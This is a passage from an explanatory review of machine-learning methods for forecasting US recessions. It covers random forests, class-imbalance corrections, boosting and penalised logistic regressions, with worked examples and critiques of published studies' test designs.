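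Nyman and Ormerod used random forests to predict the growth rate of real GDP rather than the official recession months. They used the third official estimate of GDP, which appears about three months after the quarter ends, because policymakers would have had that figure. Each leaf in such a forest holds an average growth rate, so the model forecasts growth and does not give a probability of recession.

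They tested the random forest on the 105 quarters from 1990Q2 to 2016Q2, using an expanding window that started in 1970. They compared it with the mean forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll now run by the Philadelphia Fed, which had never predicted negative growth three quarters ahead. For each set of forecasts, they regressed actual growth on the forecast and reported the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in growth that the forecasts account for. One quarter ahead, the forest scored below the survey's 0.230. Three quarters ahead, it scored 0.149, while the survey and a linear regression on the forest's own predictors both scored 0.009. Six quarters ahead, a horizon the survey doesn't cover, the forest scored 0.091 and the regression 0.025.

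These scores don't penalise bias, because the regression rescales the forecasts before measuring their fit. In forecasts made three quarters ahead, each extra percentage point of predicted growth corresponded to only 0.67 points of extra actual growth.

The table below shows the forecasts for 2008 and 2009 beside those from a later version of the work, *Understanding the Great Recession Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Nyman and Ormerod, 2020). Growth is in per cent at an annual rate. The last column gives the standard deviation across the 500 trees in the later version.

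| Quarter | Actual growth | Forecast six quarters ahead (2016) | Forecast four quarters ahead (2020) | Spread across trees (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008Q1 | 0.96 | 2.40 | 2.33 | 2.08 |
| 2008Q2 | 2.83 | 2.69 | 2.02 | 1.91 |
| 2008Q3 | −0.51 | 2.11 | 2.49 | 1.54 |
| 2008Q4 | −6.34 | 2.07 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| 2009Q1 | −5.49 | −2.63 | −2.54 | 4.35 |
| 2009Q2 | −0.74 | −3.60 | −3.10 | 4.54 |
| 2009Q3 | 2.24 | −1.93 | −2.46 | 3.69 |
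| 2009Q4 | 5.55 | 0.33 | 1.34 | 5.08 |

The test behind the six-quarter column's apparently remarkable warning used data that was not yet available when the forecasts were supposedly made. Nyman and Ormerod say they used the same training periods at every horizon, ending in the quarter just before the one they forecast. The forecast for 2009Q1, supposedly made in 2007Q3, therefore came from a forest trained on growth up to 2008Q4, including the 6.34% fall, a figure published in March 2009. The forecasts turn negative in exactly the quarter after that fall enters the training data.

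The linear regression had the same unfair help, but the professional forecasters did not. A forest can benefit more from it than the regression because a forest averages over the most similar past quarters, and the most similar quarter was often the latest one.

The 2020 version describes a cleaner test. To forecast 1990Q2, Nyman and Ormerod trained on data up to 1989Q2, and they repeated this for each quarter up to 2010Q4. Four quarters ahead, the forest's adjusted R² was 0.243, against 0.032 for the linear regression and zero for the survey. This is much better evidence that a forest can find patterns in financial data that a linear regression misses. It is still odd that forecasts based on data half a year apart turn negative for the same quarter. Short-term rates and share prices were falling by early 2008, so the signal may well be genuine, but only rerunning the code would settle whether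 it is.

Even taken at face value, the cleaner forecast would have come after the recession had begun, though before the collapse at the end of 2008. It needed data for 2008Q1, and the official peak was December 2007. The forest had forecast growth for all four quarters of 2008.

The choice of target also matters, because on the third estimates GDP was still growing in the first two quarters of 2008. Even a perfect GDP forecast would have missed the official recession's first six months. For the 1990–91 and 2001 recessions, both versions forecast growth below 1%, somewhat late, but no contraction. Both also forecast a contraction in 2009Q3, after the official trough in June, so Nyman and Ormerod's statement that the forest never predicted a recession when none occurred is true of whole episodes but not of every quarter.

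The standard deviation of forecasts across trees gave no early warning. It averaged 1.79 before 2008, stayed near that level throughout 2008, then more than doubled for 2009Q1. For 2008Q4, actual growth was about 4.5 of these standard deviations below the forecast. The standard deviation measures how much the trees' forecasts differ from one another, so it can be low even when they are all wrong.

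In the later version, adding the 10-year yield also made almost no difference to the forecasts, which is awkward for anyone who expects them to depend mainly on the yield curve. Removing household and corporate debt together cut the adjusted R² from 0.243 to 0.116. Nyman and Ormerod take this as a sign that private debt helped cause the recession, but a drop in forecasting power cannot establish that, particularly with only one debt-driven crisis in the test period.

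### Catching 95% of the recession months

*Machine Learning Prediction of Recessions* (Yazdani, 2020) used the official recession months as the target. The seven predictors were changes in payrolls, industrial production, the unemployment rate, the S&P 500, the federal funds rate and the 10-year yield, plus the gap between those two interest rates. All came from the month before the one being predicted. Because payrolls are published with a delay, a forecaster would have the data only once the month being predicted had begun. The forest therefore had to recognise a recession under way, which is much easier than forecasting one.

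Yazdani trained the models on 1959–2006 and tested them on the 156 months from January 2007 to December 2019. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Recession months caught, of 19 | False alarms, in 137 expansion months | Recall | Precision | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 18 | 8 | 95% | 69% | 0.94 |
| Probit | 17 | 12 | 89% | 59% | 0.90 |

All 19 recession months, counting the peak month, belong to the long, deep recession of 2007–09. The forest's 95% sensitivity, also called recall, therefore means that it caught 18 months of a single recession. It caught one more recession month than the probit and raised four fewer false alarms. High recall also does not imply an early signal, because an alarm that starts a month late and stays on until the trough would also catch 18 of the 19 months.

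### Making rare months count for more

Yazdani treats recession forecasting as an imbalanced classification problem. Most fitting methods count every month equally, so when only about 14% of months are in recession, a model can do well by concentrating on the expansion months. Yazdani used undersampling, which discards expansion months at random until the two kinds are equally common. Oversampling instead duplicates recession months or creates new ones by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Class weights leave the data unchanged but count each recession month several times. The simplest remedy is to leave the training unchanged and lower the probability at which the forecaster predicts a recession.

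Suppose a second split in the invented tree divides the 80 months with steady payrolls into 10 months with a flat yield curve and 70 others, with 2 recession months in each group. Weighting the tree's 16 recession months to count as much in total as its 84 expansion months makes each recession month count 5.25 times.

| Leaf | Recession months | Probability, unweighted | Probability, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
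| Payrolls fell | 12 of 20 | 60% | 89% |
| Payrolls steady, curve flat | 2 of 10 | 20% | 57% |
| Payrolls steady, curve not flat | 2 of 70 | 3% | 13% |

With a 50% cut-off, the unweighted tree signals recession in 20 months, 12 of them correctly, and the weighted tree signals it in 30 months, 14 of them correctly. Weighting raises recall from 75% to 88%, but it also doubles false alarms from 8 to 16 and lowers precision from 60% to 47%. Lowering the unweighted tree's cut-off to 16% would have produced the same signals as the weighted tree.

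Weighting changes the tree's probabilities but not the order of its leaves, so the ROC AUC stays the same. The weighted tree's average recession probability is 33%, although recessions occurred in 16% of the months, and its Brier score is 0.121 instead of 0.083.

In a real forest the weights also affect which splits the program chooses, so the ranking could improve. Evidence from other fields suggests that it seldom does. For logistic regression, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that the corrections did not improve ROC AUC and led to strong overestimates of the rarer outcome's probability. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews later tests, including one with 1,566 medical prediction models, and concludes that tuning the threshold adjusts recall just as well without distorting the probabilities.

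Some remedies do more harm than others. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested them on forests and gradient boosting with five public datasets, none about recessions. The average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.052 without any correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Undersampling did damage partly because it left so little data, which is a serious concern when the full sample is only a few hundred months.

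On recessions themselves, however, *Recession Forecasting With Big Data* reports that gradient boosting with extra weight on recession months forecast US recessions better out of sample than ordinary gradient boosting. Weighting may therefore be worth trying if the researcher checks the probabilities afterwards.

### The 2026 follow-up

Yazdani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Sequence Models for US Recession Prediction*, doubled the number of predictors to 14 and extended the data to December 2024. On the same task of recognising a recession from the previous month's data, the forest had a ROC AUC of 0.995 and a PR AUC of 0.970 for January 2007 to December 2024, when the base rate was 9.3%. Yazdani's abstract describes such scores as out-of-sample, but the training data ran to March 2020, so they included 159 of the 216 test months and every recession month in the test period except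 April 2020, 19 of 20. Yazdani discloses the overlap but attributes the improvement on the 2020 results to better predictors and the strong signal from the pandemic, although the overlap is a simpler explanation.

The forest's Brier score of 0.067 is oddly poor for a model that ranks months almost perfectly. A constant forecast of the base rate would have scored 0.084. Undersampling probably accounts for much of this. Yazdani kept all 94 recession months in the training data and only 94 of the 628 expansion months, which teaches the forest that recession is as likely as expansion. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, give a standard formula for undoing this:

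$$p=\frac{\beta q}{1-(1-\beta)\,q}$$

Here $q$ is the probability from the model trained on the reduced data, $p$ is the corrected probability, and $\beta$ is the share of expansion months kept, about 0.15. A reported 50% becomes 13%, the base rate in the training data. The correction lowers the forest's 2022–24 readings from 35–50% to roughly 7–13%, no higher than the long-run average. Yazdani describes the uncorrected readings as a sign of elevated risk.

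These corrected figures are approximate, because Phelps and colleagues show that the formula is unreliable for forests. In their test on Canadian wildfires, the corrected number of expected fires varied by more than 40% depending on the forest's settings and the share of data kept, though neither should have affected it. They recommend learning the correction from data instead, by comparing forecast probabilities with what happened. In Liu's tests, this kind of recalibration cut the error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021.

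Liu set aside 30% of the training data to correct the forest's probabilities. Doing the same with US data since 1959 would remove two or three of the nine recessions from the forest's training data and leave only those to fit the correction. A forecaster who needs believable probabilities would do better to train the forest on all the months and lower the alarm threshold.

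## How does boosting pick out recession signals, and what did it find?

Boosting grows trees one after another, with each new tree concentrating on the months that the earlier ones got wrong, whereas a random forest grows its trees separately and averages them. The trees in boosting are usually very small. The smallest, called a stump, has a single split, such as "recession if payrolls fell last month, otherwise expansion".

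Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced AdaBoost, the best-known early version of boosting, in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They explain the idea with a gambler who asks an expert how to bet on horses. The expert can't state a complete system but can always give a rough rule for a particular set of races, such as betting on the horse with the most recent wins. Each rule need only be a little better than guessing. The gambler has to decide which races to ask about next and how to combine the rules.

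### One round of AdaBoost

Take twelve months of data, each with a weight of 1/12, and suppose that the best available stump gets three of them wrong. Its error $\varepsilon$ is the total weight of those three months, 0.25. The weight of its vote in the final decision is

$$\alpha=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=\tfrac12\ln 3=0.549$$

A stump with an error of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, would get a vote of zero. AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each month the stump misclassified by $e^{\alpha}$ and the weight of each month it classified correctly by $e^{-\alpha}$, and rescales all twelve weights to sum to 1.

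| | Months | Weight of each before | Weight of each after | Total weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump was right | 9 | 1/12 | 1/18 | 1/2 |
| Stump was wrong | 3 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The three missed months now carry half the total weight. The same stump would have a weighted error of 0.5 in the next round, so the program has to use a different one. After the last round, each stump outputs +1 for recession or −1 for expansion, and the sign of their weighted sum is the forecast.

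Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training months the final vote gets wrong is at most $\exp(-2\sum_m(\tfrac12-\varepsilon_m)^2)$, where $\varepsilon_m$ is the error in round $m$. If every stump had an error of 0.25, the vote would classify all twelve months correctly after twenty rounds. The bound applies only to the months used for fitting.

Serena Ng's lecture *Boosting Recessions* (Ng 2013), published in a journal the following year, uses AdaBoost to classify the twelve months of 2001 from three indicators, each lagged three months: help-wanted advertising, new manufacturing orders, and the 10-year yield minus the federal funds rate. The first stump, on help-wanted advertising, misclassified February and October, so those two months each had a weight of 0.25 in the second round, against 0.05 for each of the others. After five stumps, the weighted vote was right for all twelve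 months, though December was close: stumps with a combined weight of 2.09 voted for expansion and stumps with 1.88 for recession.

### Fitting the error that remains

AdaBoost gives a yes or a no, while a forecaster usually wants a probability. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, turned boosting into a more general method, gradient boosting. For recessions it builds up a score $F$, the log-odds, which converts into a probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-F})$:

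1. Start every month at the base rate.
2. Compute the remaining error, $y-p$, for each month.
3. Fit a small tree to those errors.
4. Add a fraction $\nu$ of the tree's correction to $F$. This fraction is the learning rate.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after $M$ trees.

In the invented example from the account of decision trees, 16 of the 100 months were in recession. Every month starts with a predicted recession probability $p$ of 16%, so the error is 0.84 in a recession month and −0.16 in an expansion month. A stump on payrolls separates the 20 months in which payrolls fell from the other 80. The average error is 0.44 in the first group and −0.11 in the second. The usual correction to $F$ is the average error divided by $p(1-p)$, which gives 3.27 for the first group and −0.82 for the second.

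Applying the full correction would raise the first group's recession probability from 16% to 83%, though only 60% of its months were in recession. A learning rate of 0.1 raises it only to 21%, and a rate of 0.01 to 16.4%. The next tree then fits the slightly smaller errors that remain, and may split on a different indicator.

Boosting usually forecasts better with small steps. In one of Friedman's simulations, with 5,000 observations, full steps (a learning rate of 1) did best after 15 trees, with an error 0.48 times that of a constant forecast. A learning rate of 0.06 cut that ratio to 0.32 but needed 326 trees. Friedman could not fully explain the improvement.

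The stopping point matters more for boosting than for a forest, where extra trees do no harm. Boosting keeps reducing the error on the training months until it is fitting noise, and its probabilities get worse before its classifications do. In the same set of simulations, with full steps and a yes-or-no outcome, the probabilities were best after 20 trees, while the share of wrong classifications was lowest after 436. A boosted model can therefore give accurate recession signals while its Brier score gets worse.

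Ridgeway (2024), in *Generalized Boosted Models*, the guide to the widely used program gbm, recommends using the smallest learning rate that computing time allows and choosing the number of trees by cross-validation. However, cross-validation is less reliable for time-ordered monthly data.

Boosted stumps also can't capture interactions between indicators, as forests can, because each stump uses one indicator and the log-odds are a sum of separate effects. Several stumps on the yield curve can together make the estimated risk rise in steps, steeply at some levels and hardly at all at others, but the model can't give a flat curve more weight when payrolls are falling. Larger trees could, but Ng ruled them out because there were so many candidate predictors.

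### Up to 1,596 candidates

Ng used 132 monthly series, their past values, and past values of the recession indicator to forecast whether the US would be in recession in the exact month 3, 6 or 12 months ahead. The largest set had 1,596 candidate predictors, far more than the 610 months of data from March 1961 to December 2011. An ordinary logit can't handle more predictors than months, but boosting can, because it adds one predictor at a time and leaves out those it never selects. For the 12-month forecasts, using 12 past values of each series instead of 4 tripled the candidates from 532 to 1,596, but the number selected rose only from 80 to 107. Fewer than ten predictors mattered much at any horizon, and most of those were interest-rate spreads.

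Fitted to the full sample, the model produced clear spikes for the recessions before 1990, but at the 12-month horizon it showed almost no response to the three that came later. It is odd that such a flexible method missed recessions in its own sample, and a software setting may partly explain it. Ng had the gbm program train on half the sample and use the other half to choose the number of trees. According to Ridgeway, gbm trains on the first half of the rows. If the months were in date order, the trees were fitted only to data up to July 1986, and the later recessions could affect only the number of trees.

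Ng next fitted one model to the months up to August 1986 and another to the months after. Each model followed the recessions in its own period well but failed on those in the other. The earlier model's failure on the later recessions was most obvious at 12 months. She concludes that no single model fits both periods.

Overfitting would produce the same pattern. The later half contains only three recessions, and with hundreds of candidate predictors, some will line up with all three by chance. A model built on those predictors would fail on the other half even if the economy had never changed. Some independent evidence suggests the economy did change, because the term spread, which ranks months without any fitting, also did much worse at the 3-month horizon in Liu and Moench's later period. But Ng's split can't show how much of the failure comes from changes in the economy and how much from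 the method.

The 3-month model for the later half also relied heavily on information a forecaster often would not have had. About 65% of its predictor importance, a measure of how much each predictor improves the fit, came from whether the economy had been in recession four months earlier. The committee that dates US recessions did not announce the November 2001 trough, for example, until July 2003.

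### 407 forecasts and a generous definition of a warning

To test the method out of sample, Ng refitted the model 407 times, each time on the most recent 180 months, and forecast one month. The 12-month-ahead forecasts cover February 1978 to December 2011. A moving window drops older data, so relationships that no longer hold stop affecting the forecasts, but fifteen years contain very few recessions. The window for the 12-month-ahead forecast of April 2001, the first month of that year's recession, included only the 1990–91 recession. The window for January 2008 included only the 2001 recession. A model fitted to a single recession will forecast the next one only if the two resemble each other.

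The forecasts seldom reached the cut-offs of 0.65 or more that earlier researchers had used, so Ng counted a signal when a probability was more than 1.65 standard deviations above the average forecast. Her cut-offs were 0.435 for forecasts 3 months ahead, 0.444 for 6 months and 0.304 for 12 months. The average covers the whole test period, so nobody could have calculated these cut-offs in 1980. She looked for signals in the 12 months before each of the first two peaks and the 18 months before each of the last three. The table gives the readings she reports, with the month each forecast was for.

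| Peak | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 0.545 (December 1979) | 0.718 (August 1979) | 0.313 (June 1979) |
| July 1981 | 0.899 (July 1980) | 0.794 (July 1980) | 0.339 (July 1980) |
| July 1990 | 0.414 (November 1989) | 0.317 (December 1989) | 0.238 (March 1990) |
| March 2001 | 0.224 (September 2000) | 0.104 (February 2001) | 0.739 (January 2000) |
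| December 2007 | 0.003 (June 2006) | 0.606 (May 2007) | 0.416 (January 2007) |

None of these months falls within the recession in its row. The 12-month model gave a 74% chance that the economy would be in recession in January 2000, fourteen months before the peak. Ng trained the models to predict whether the economy would be in recession in an exact month, so that forecast was a false alarm. The three signals in the 1981 row correctly forecast the last month of the 1980 recession. The table is therefore evidence that the probabilities often rose at some point in the year or so before a peak, which is a much weaker achievement than forecasting the month.

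Some forecasts for actual recession months were better. The 3-month model's recession probability was 0.650 for July 2008 and stayed high for several months. The 6-month model's probability for August 2001 was 0.449, just above its cut-off. For the 1990–91 recession, however, the 3-month probability did not pass 0.5 until June 1991, three months after the trough. There were also false alarms around 1985, when no recession was near and a corporate bond spread was the main predictor.

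Before the 2007–09 recession, the 12-month model's probability reached 0.65 for February 2007, fell back, and rose again to 0.54 for December. Ng describes such signals as "sporadic and easy to miss". She suspects that the forecasts fluctuate because the models have almost no memory of the state of the economy and tend to select predictors at isolated past dates. *LGB+* (2026) adds linear steps to the boosting sequence because simple linear persistence often dominates at short horizons in economic series in general.

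Billakanti and Shin list Ng's work among studies in which non-parametric methods can outperform logit. The 2013 version of Ng's work does not test this, since it does not compare boosting with a logit or with the term spread, and it reports no ROC AUC.

### Eighteen indicators and a proper benchmark

Travis Berge, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, did make such a comparison in *Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (2013), a working paper that became a journal article in 2015. He used only 18 well-known indicators, with data from January 1973 to June 2013. The target was again one exact month, at horizons of 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months.

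Berge compared four ways of combining the indicators:

- Equal weights takes the plain average of 18 logits, each with one predictor.
- Bayesian model averaging considers every possible combination of the 18, which makes 262,144 models, and gives more weight to those that fit better after a penalty for size.
- Linear boosting adds a small straight-line effect of one indicator at each step. The result is a logit with shrunken coefficients.
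- Non-linear boosting replaces the straight lines with splines, which are smooth curves.

Neither kind of boosting uses trees. Both use a learning rate of 0.1 and stop when the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises complexity, is lowest.

The out-of-sample test used an expanding window and made 338 forecasts at each horizon, for May 1985 to June 2013. These months include three recessions. The ROC AUCs were:

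| Method | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.819 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.928 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.812 |
| Linear boosting | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.868 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Non-linear boosting | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.943 | 0.926 | 0.863 |

Non-linear boosting ranked first at every horizon and scored above 0.90 at all but the longest. The equally weighted average did badly because most indicators are useful only at some horizons, and it gives those that are useless at a given horizon the same weight as the rest.

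Liu and Moench's probits are roughly comparable to the boosting models, since they had the same exact-month target and nearly the same test months. At 12 months, their best three-predictor probit scored 0.90, against 0.943 for non-linear boosting. At 18 and 24 months, the probit using only the spread came within 0.02 of non-linear boosting.

### Is the improvement significant?

Berge's formal benchmark was the best single predictor at each date, chosen by its ROC AUC on the data up to then. The Giacomini–White test, which asks whether one set of forecasts has a lower average loss than another, gave these p-values for non-linear boosting:

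| Measure of loss | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Squared error | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The two rows lead to different conclusions, and the second deserves more trust because absolute error favours overconfident forecasts of rare events. If the true chance of recession is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while a forecast of zero has one of only 0.10. With squared error, which the Brier score uses, the 10% forecast does better, with an expected error of 0.09 compared with 0.10 for the forecast of zero.

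On squared error, none of the four methods beat the best single predictor at the 5% significance level at any horizon of 6 months or longer. Equal weights was significantly worse at all of these horizons. The test period included just three recessions, so a real improvement could easily fail to reach significance, and these results don't settle whether any of the methods improves on the best single predictor.

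The in-sample results suggest where the possible gain at 12 months came from. A logit using only the slope of the yield curve had a BIC of 289.4 (lower is better), and linear boosting with all 18 indicators available had 291.3, so the extra indicators did not improve the BIC when their effects had to be linear. A logit that included all 18 without shrinkage did much worse, at 369.5. Non-linear boosting reached 275.9. Making the effect of the slope non-linear would not change how it ranks months unless the effect reversed direction at some point, so much of the rise in ROC AUC probably came from non-linear effects of other indicators. At 0, 18 and 24 months, linear boosting had a lower BIC than non-linear boosting.

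A high ROC AUC also did not guarantee a usable warning, because it measures only how well a model ranks recession months above other months. For the 2001 recession, only non-linear boosting gave a sustained signal 12 months ahead, with probabilities above 65% for September 2001 to January 2002. The recession ran from April to November, so the signal missed the first five months and continued for two months too long. For 2007–09, Bayesian model averaging gave the highest 12-month probability of the four methods, 45% for February 2008. The non-linear model could still have ranked the months of that recession above most others.

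### Why did one model hold up better?

The ROC AUC of Berge's non-linear model was 0.953 in sample and 0.943 out of sample at 12 months, and 0.970 and 0.923 at 6 months. These losses are small for a flexible method. Ng's models, by contrast, fitted each half of the sample well but failed on the other half. The linear version of Berge's model kept using mostly the same indicators as the window expanded, whereas Bayesian model averaging dropped several from its 12-month forecasts after the 2007–09 recession.

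The likeliest reasons are the number of candidate indicators and the length of the training data. Berge's program had 18 indicators and kept every earlier recession since 1973, while Ng's had several hundred and, by the 2000s, often only one recession to learn from. Berge picked the 18 in 2013, however, when data already showed which indicators had moved in 2008, and that may have helped. The studies also differ in their learners and stopping rules. Running Ng's list on an expanding window, or Berge's on a 15-year one, would separate these explanations, but neither economist reports doing so. For now, the safer choice for a forecaster who uses boosting is a short list of predictors and the longest history available, even if it includes decades in which the economy worked differently.

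## What have penalised regressions achieved with a hundred indicators?

Berge's boosting performed well with 18 indicators, but Ng's did not with several hundred candidates. Penalised regressions are another way to handle a long list. The forecaster keeps all the series but penalises large coefficients, so a series gets much weight only if the data clearly support it. The model is usually still a logit, which is similar to the yield-curve probit. Each indicator in a logit adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of recession.

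### Why an ordinary logit breaks down

In an ordinary logit, the recession probability $p_t$ given in month $t$ for month $t+h$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_{jt}$$

and the researcher picks the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_t \left[\,y_{t+h}\ln p_t+(1-y_{t+h})\ln(1-p_t)\right]$$

Billakanti and Shin use 122 series, each with its current value and its values 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. That makes 488 predictors, but their first training sample has at most 360 months. With more predictors than months, some set of coefficients will almost always give a positive score to every recession month and a negative score to every expansion month. Statisticians call this complete separation. Doubling those coefficients always raises the likelihood, so no best set exists. In practice the software stops at arbitrary large values, and the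 forecasts jump between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

Separation can happen with fewer predictors too. Chung (2023), in *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession*, used at most 100, and the unpenalised logits still produced probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that Chung omitted them from the charts. Chung cites a rule of thumb that there should be at least ten recession months per predictor. The data had only 2.6 to 3.9 recession months per series, and fewer than one per coefficient once the model included four past values of each series.

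Correlated predictors make a logit's coefficients unreliable even without separation. FRED-MD contains the spreads of several Treasury yields over the federal funds rate, and the 5-year and 10-year spreads usually move together. A logit with a coefficient of −1 on the 10-year spread and 0 on the 5-year will fit the past about as well as one with −6 and +5, so the choice between them depends on noise. But if the 10-year spread rises by half a point while the 5-year is unchanged, a recession probability of 20% falls to 13% with the first set of coefficients and to about 1% with the second.

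### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

A penalty settles the matter by subtracting a cost for large coefficients from the log-likelihood:

$$\text{ridge:}\quad \max_\beta\; \ell(\beta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

$$\text{lasso:}\quad \max_\beta\; \ell(\beta)-\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

$$\text{elastic net:}\quad \max_\beta\; \ell(\beta)-\lambda\left[\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2\right]$$

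The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the mix of the two kinds in the elastic net. Some papers omit the factors of one half, which changes the values of the settings but not the method. The intercept is not penalised. Researchers first standardise every series to the same spread, because otherwise a series with a small spread would need a larger coefficient and be penalised more.

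The difference between the penalties is easiest to see with squared errors in place of the logit likelihood, and with two standardised predictors that are uncorrelated. Each coefficient then has its own small problem. If $b$ is the unpenalised coefficient, lasso minimises $\tfrac12(\beta-b)^2+\lambda|\beta|$, and ridge minimises $\tfrac12(\beta-b)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\beta^2$. With unpenalised coefficients of 0.9 and 0.3 and a penalty of 0.4, the solutions are:

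| Method | Rule | 0.9 becomes | 0.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Divide by 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Lasso | Subtract 0.4, stop at zero | 0.50 | 0 |
| Elastic net, $\alpha=0.5$ | Subtract 0.2, stop at zero, divide by 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

Ridge shrinks both coefficients by the same proportion and never removes a predictor. Lasso subtracts the same amount from the size of each, which eliminates the weaker one. In a logit, the software finds the solution step by step, but the pattern is similar. Any of the penalties also keeps the coefficients from growing without limit under complete separation, because the added penalty from larger coefficients eventually exceeds the gain in likelihood.

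### Why lasso's selection is unstable

Suppose two series are identical and their coefficients should sum to 0.5. The lasso penalty is the same whether one coefficient is 0.5 and the other zero, or both are 0.25. Ridge penalises the sum of squares, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.125 in the second, so it splits the weight evenly. Real series are never quite identical, and lasso tends to keep whichever fits the training months slightly better. A few more months of data can reverse that choice. The ridge part of the elastic net tends to spread the weight across similar series.

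In *Yield Spread Selection in Predicting Recession Probabilities*, Choi, Ge and colleagues (2021) started a lasso logit with nine Treasury yields, from 3 months to 20 years, and raised the penalty until only two remained. For forecasts 12 months ahead, lasso always kept the 3-month yield. The other was the 7-year yield when the training data ended in 1995 or 2015, and the 20-year yield when they ended in 2005.

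The instability did little harm to the forecasts, because neighbouring yields carry much the same information. In forecasts of whether the economy would be in recession exactly 12 months later, tested on 1996 to July 2020, the lasso pair had a ROC AUC of 0.850 and the ordinary 10-year minus 3-month spread had 0.846. The ordinary spread did slightly better on predictive likelihood, which also takes the size of the probabilities into account. Choi and colleagues concluded that the lasso pair gave no significant improvement. The instability is a greater problem for interpretation, because anyone who took the 2005 result as proof that 20-year yields matter most would have had to abandon that view at the next update.

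### Twenty-five series in real time

Chung tested five logits on the two most recent recessions: a plain one, one that weights recession months more heavily, and lasso, ridge and elastic-net versions with the same weights. Comparing the weighted logit with the last three isolates the effect of the penalty. The models used 25 economic and financial series starting in 1967, with the figures and recession dates that a forecaster would have had at the time. Using an expanding window, Chung made 180 forecasts at each horizon, one for whether each month from November 2006 to October 2021 would be in recession.

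The newest figures were two months old when each forecast was made, so the 12-month forecast had to predict 14 months beyond the latest data. Chung chose the penalties on overlapping 24-year blocks of training data, fitting on the earlier part of each block and checking on the later part. The blocks were long enough for both parts to contain a recession. Chung used the same procedure to set the probability at which a model signalled a recession, so neither choice used the test months.

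The table gives the PR AUC of each model. The published percentages imply 20 recession months and 160 expansion months, so guessing would score 0.111. The last two columns convert the ridge model's percentages into months.

| Horizon | Plain logit | Weighted logit | Lasso | Elastic net | Ridge | Ridge: recession months caught, of 20 | Ridge: false-alarm months, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
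| Current month | 0.365 | 0.367 | 0.387 | 0.452 | 0.534 | 17 | 16 |
| 1 month | 0.243 | 0.258 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.555 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 months | 0.170 | 0.216 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.519 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 months | 0.171 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.305 | 0.416 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 months | 0.249 | 0.311 | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.385 | 11 | 21 |

Ridge had the highest PR AUC at every horizon. At 3 months, its PR AUC was more than twice that of the weighted logit, which used the same data and weights, so the penalty made a large difference. The ROC AUCs at that horizon were 0.927 for ridge, 0.655 for the weighted logit and 0.524 for the plain logit.

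One month ahead, the ridge model correctly predicted 17 of the 18 months of the Great Recession and neither month of the 2020 recession. Chung concludes that the Great Recession was largely predictable in real time and the pandemic recession was not. The evidence for predictability comes from a single recession. It's also unclear how early the first warning came, because the penalised models' probabilities were already high when the test began in November 2006, more than a year before the recession. Some of the false alarms probably come from those early months.

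Chung also refitted the weighted logit on the few predictors that lasso had selected most often. At 3 months this raised its PR AUC from 0.216 to 0.389, about the same as lasso's own score, though with some hindsight, because the list comes from selections made throughout the test period. Ridge, which keeps every predictor but shrinks the coefficients, scored 0.519, so keeping weak predictors with small coefficients helped more than dropping them.

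At 12 months, by contrast, lasso used a term spread in all 180 refits, added residential investment in 6% of them, and ignored the other 23 series, so it was effectively a yield-curve logit. (Chung defines the spread with a 5-year yield in the list of data but with a 10-year yield in the results.) Lasso's ROC AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.816 for ridge on all 25 series, although ridge had a slightly higher PR AUC. Lasso caught 13 recession months with 24 false alarms, and ridge caught 11 with 21. The additional series therefore improved the 12-month forecasts little, if at all.

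Ridge's lead also depends on how recessions are dated. As a check, Chung replaced the official dates with ones computed from four monthly series, including payrolls and industrial production. Lasso or elastic net then had the highest ROC AUC at every horizon, and at 12 months lasso scored 0.953 and ridge 0.777. The new dates agree closely with the official ones over the full history, but the published percentages for most of the models imply 38 recession months in the test period instead of the official 20. The evidence for using some penalty is much stronger than for choosing ridge.

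Research on Germany offers a loose parallel. *Forecasting Recessions in Germany with Feature Selection and Machine Learning* (Rademacher, 2025) reports that regularised regressions gave the most accurate signals, although a random forest using four selected indicators had the highest ROC AUC in the final test.

### Turning each series into a warning flag

A logit with a ridge penalty is still linear in its indicators, so a rise in payroll growth from 3% to 4% lowers the log-odds of recession by as much as a rise from −1% to 0%, which is hard to believe. Trees avoid this by splitting at thresholds. Billakanti and Shin wanted to know whether a penalised logit could get the same benefit if they put the thresholds into the data first.

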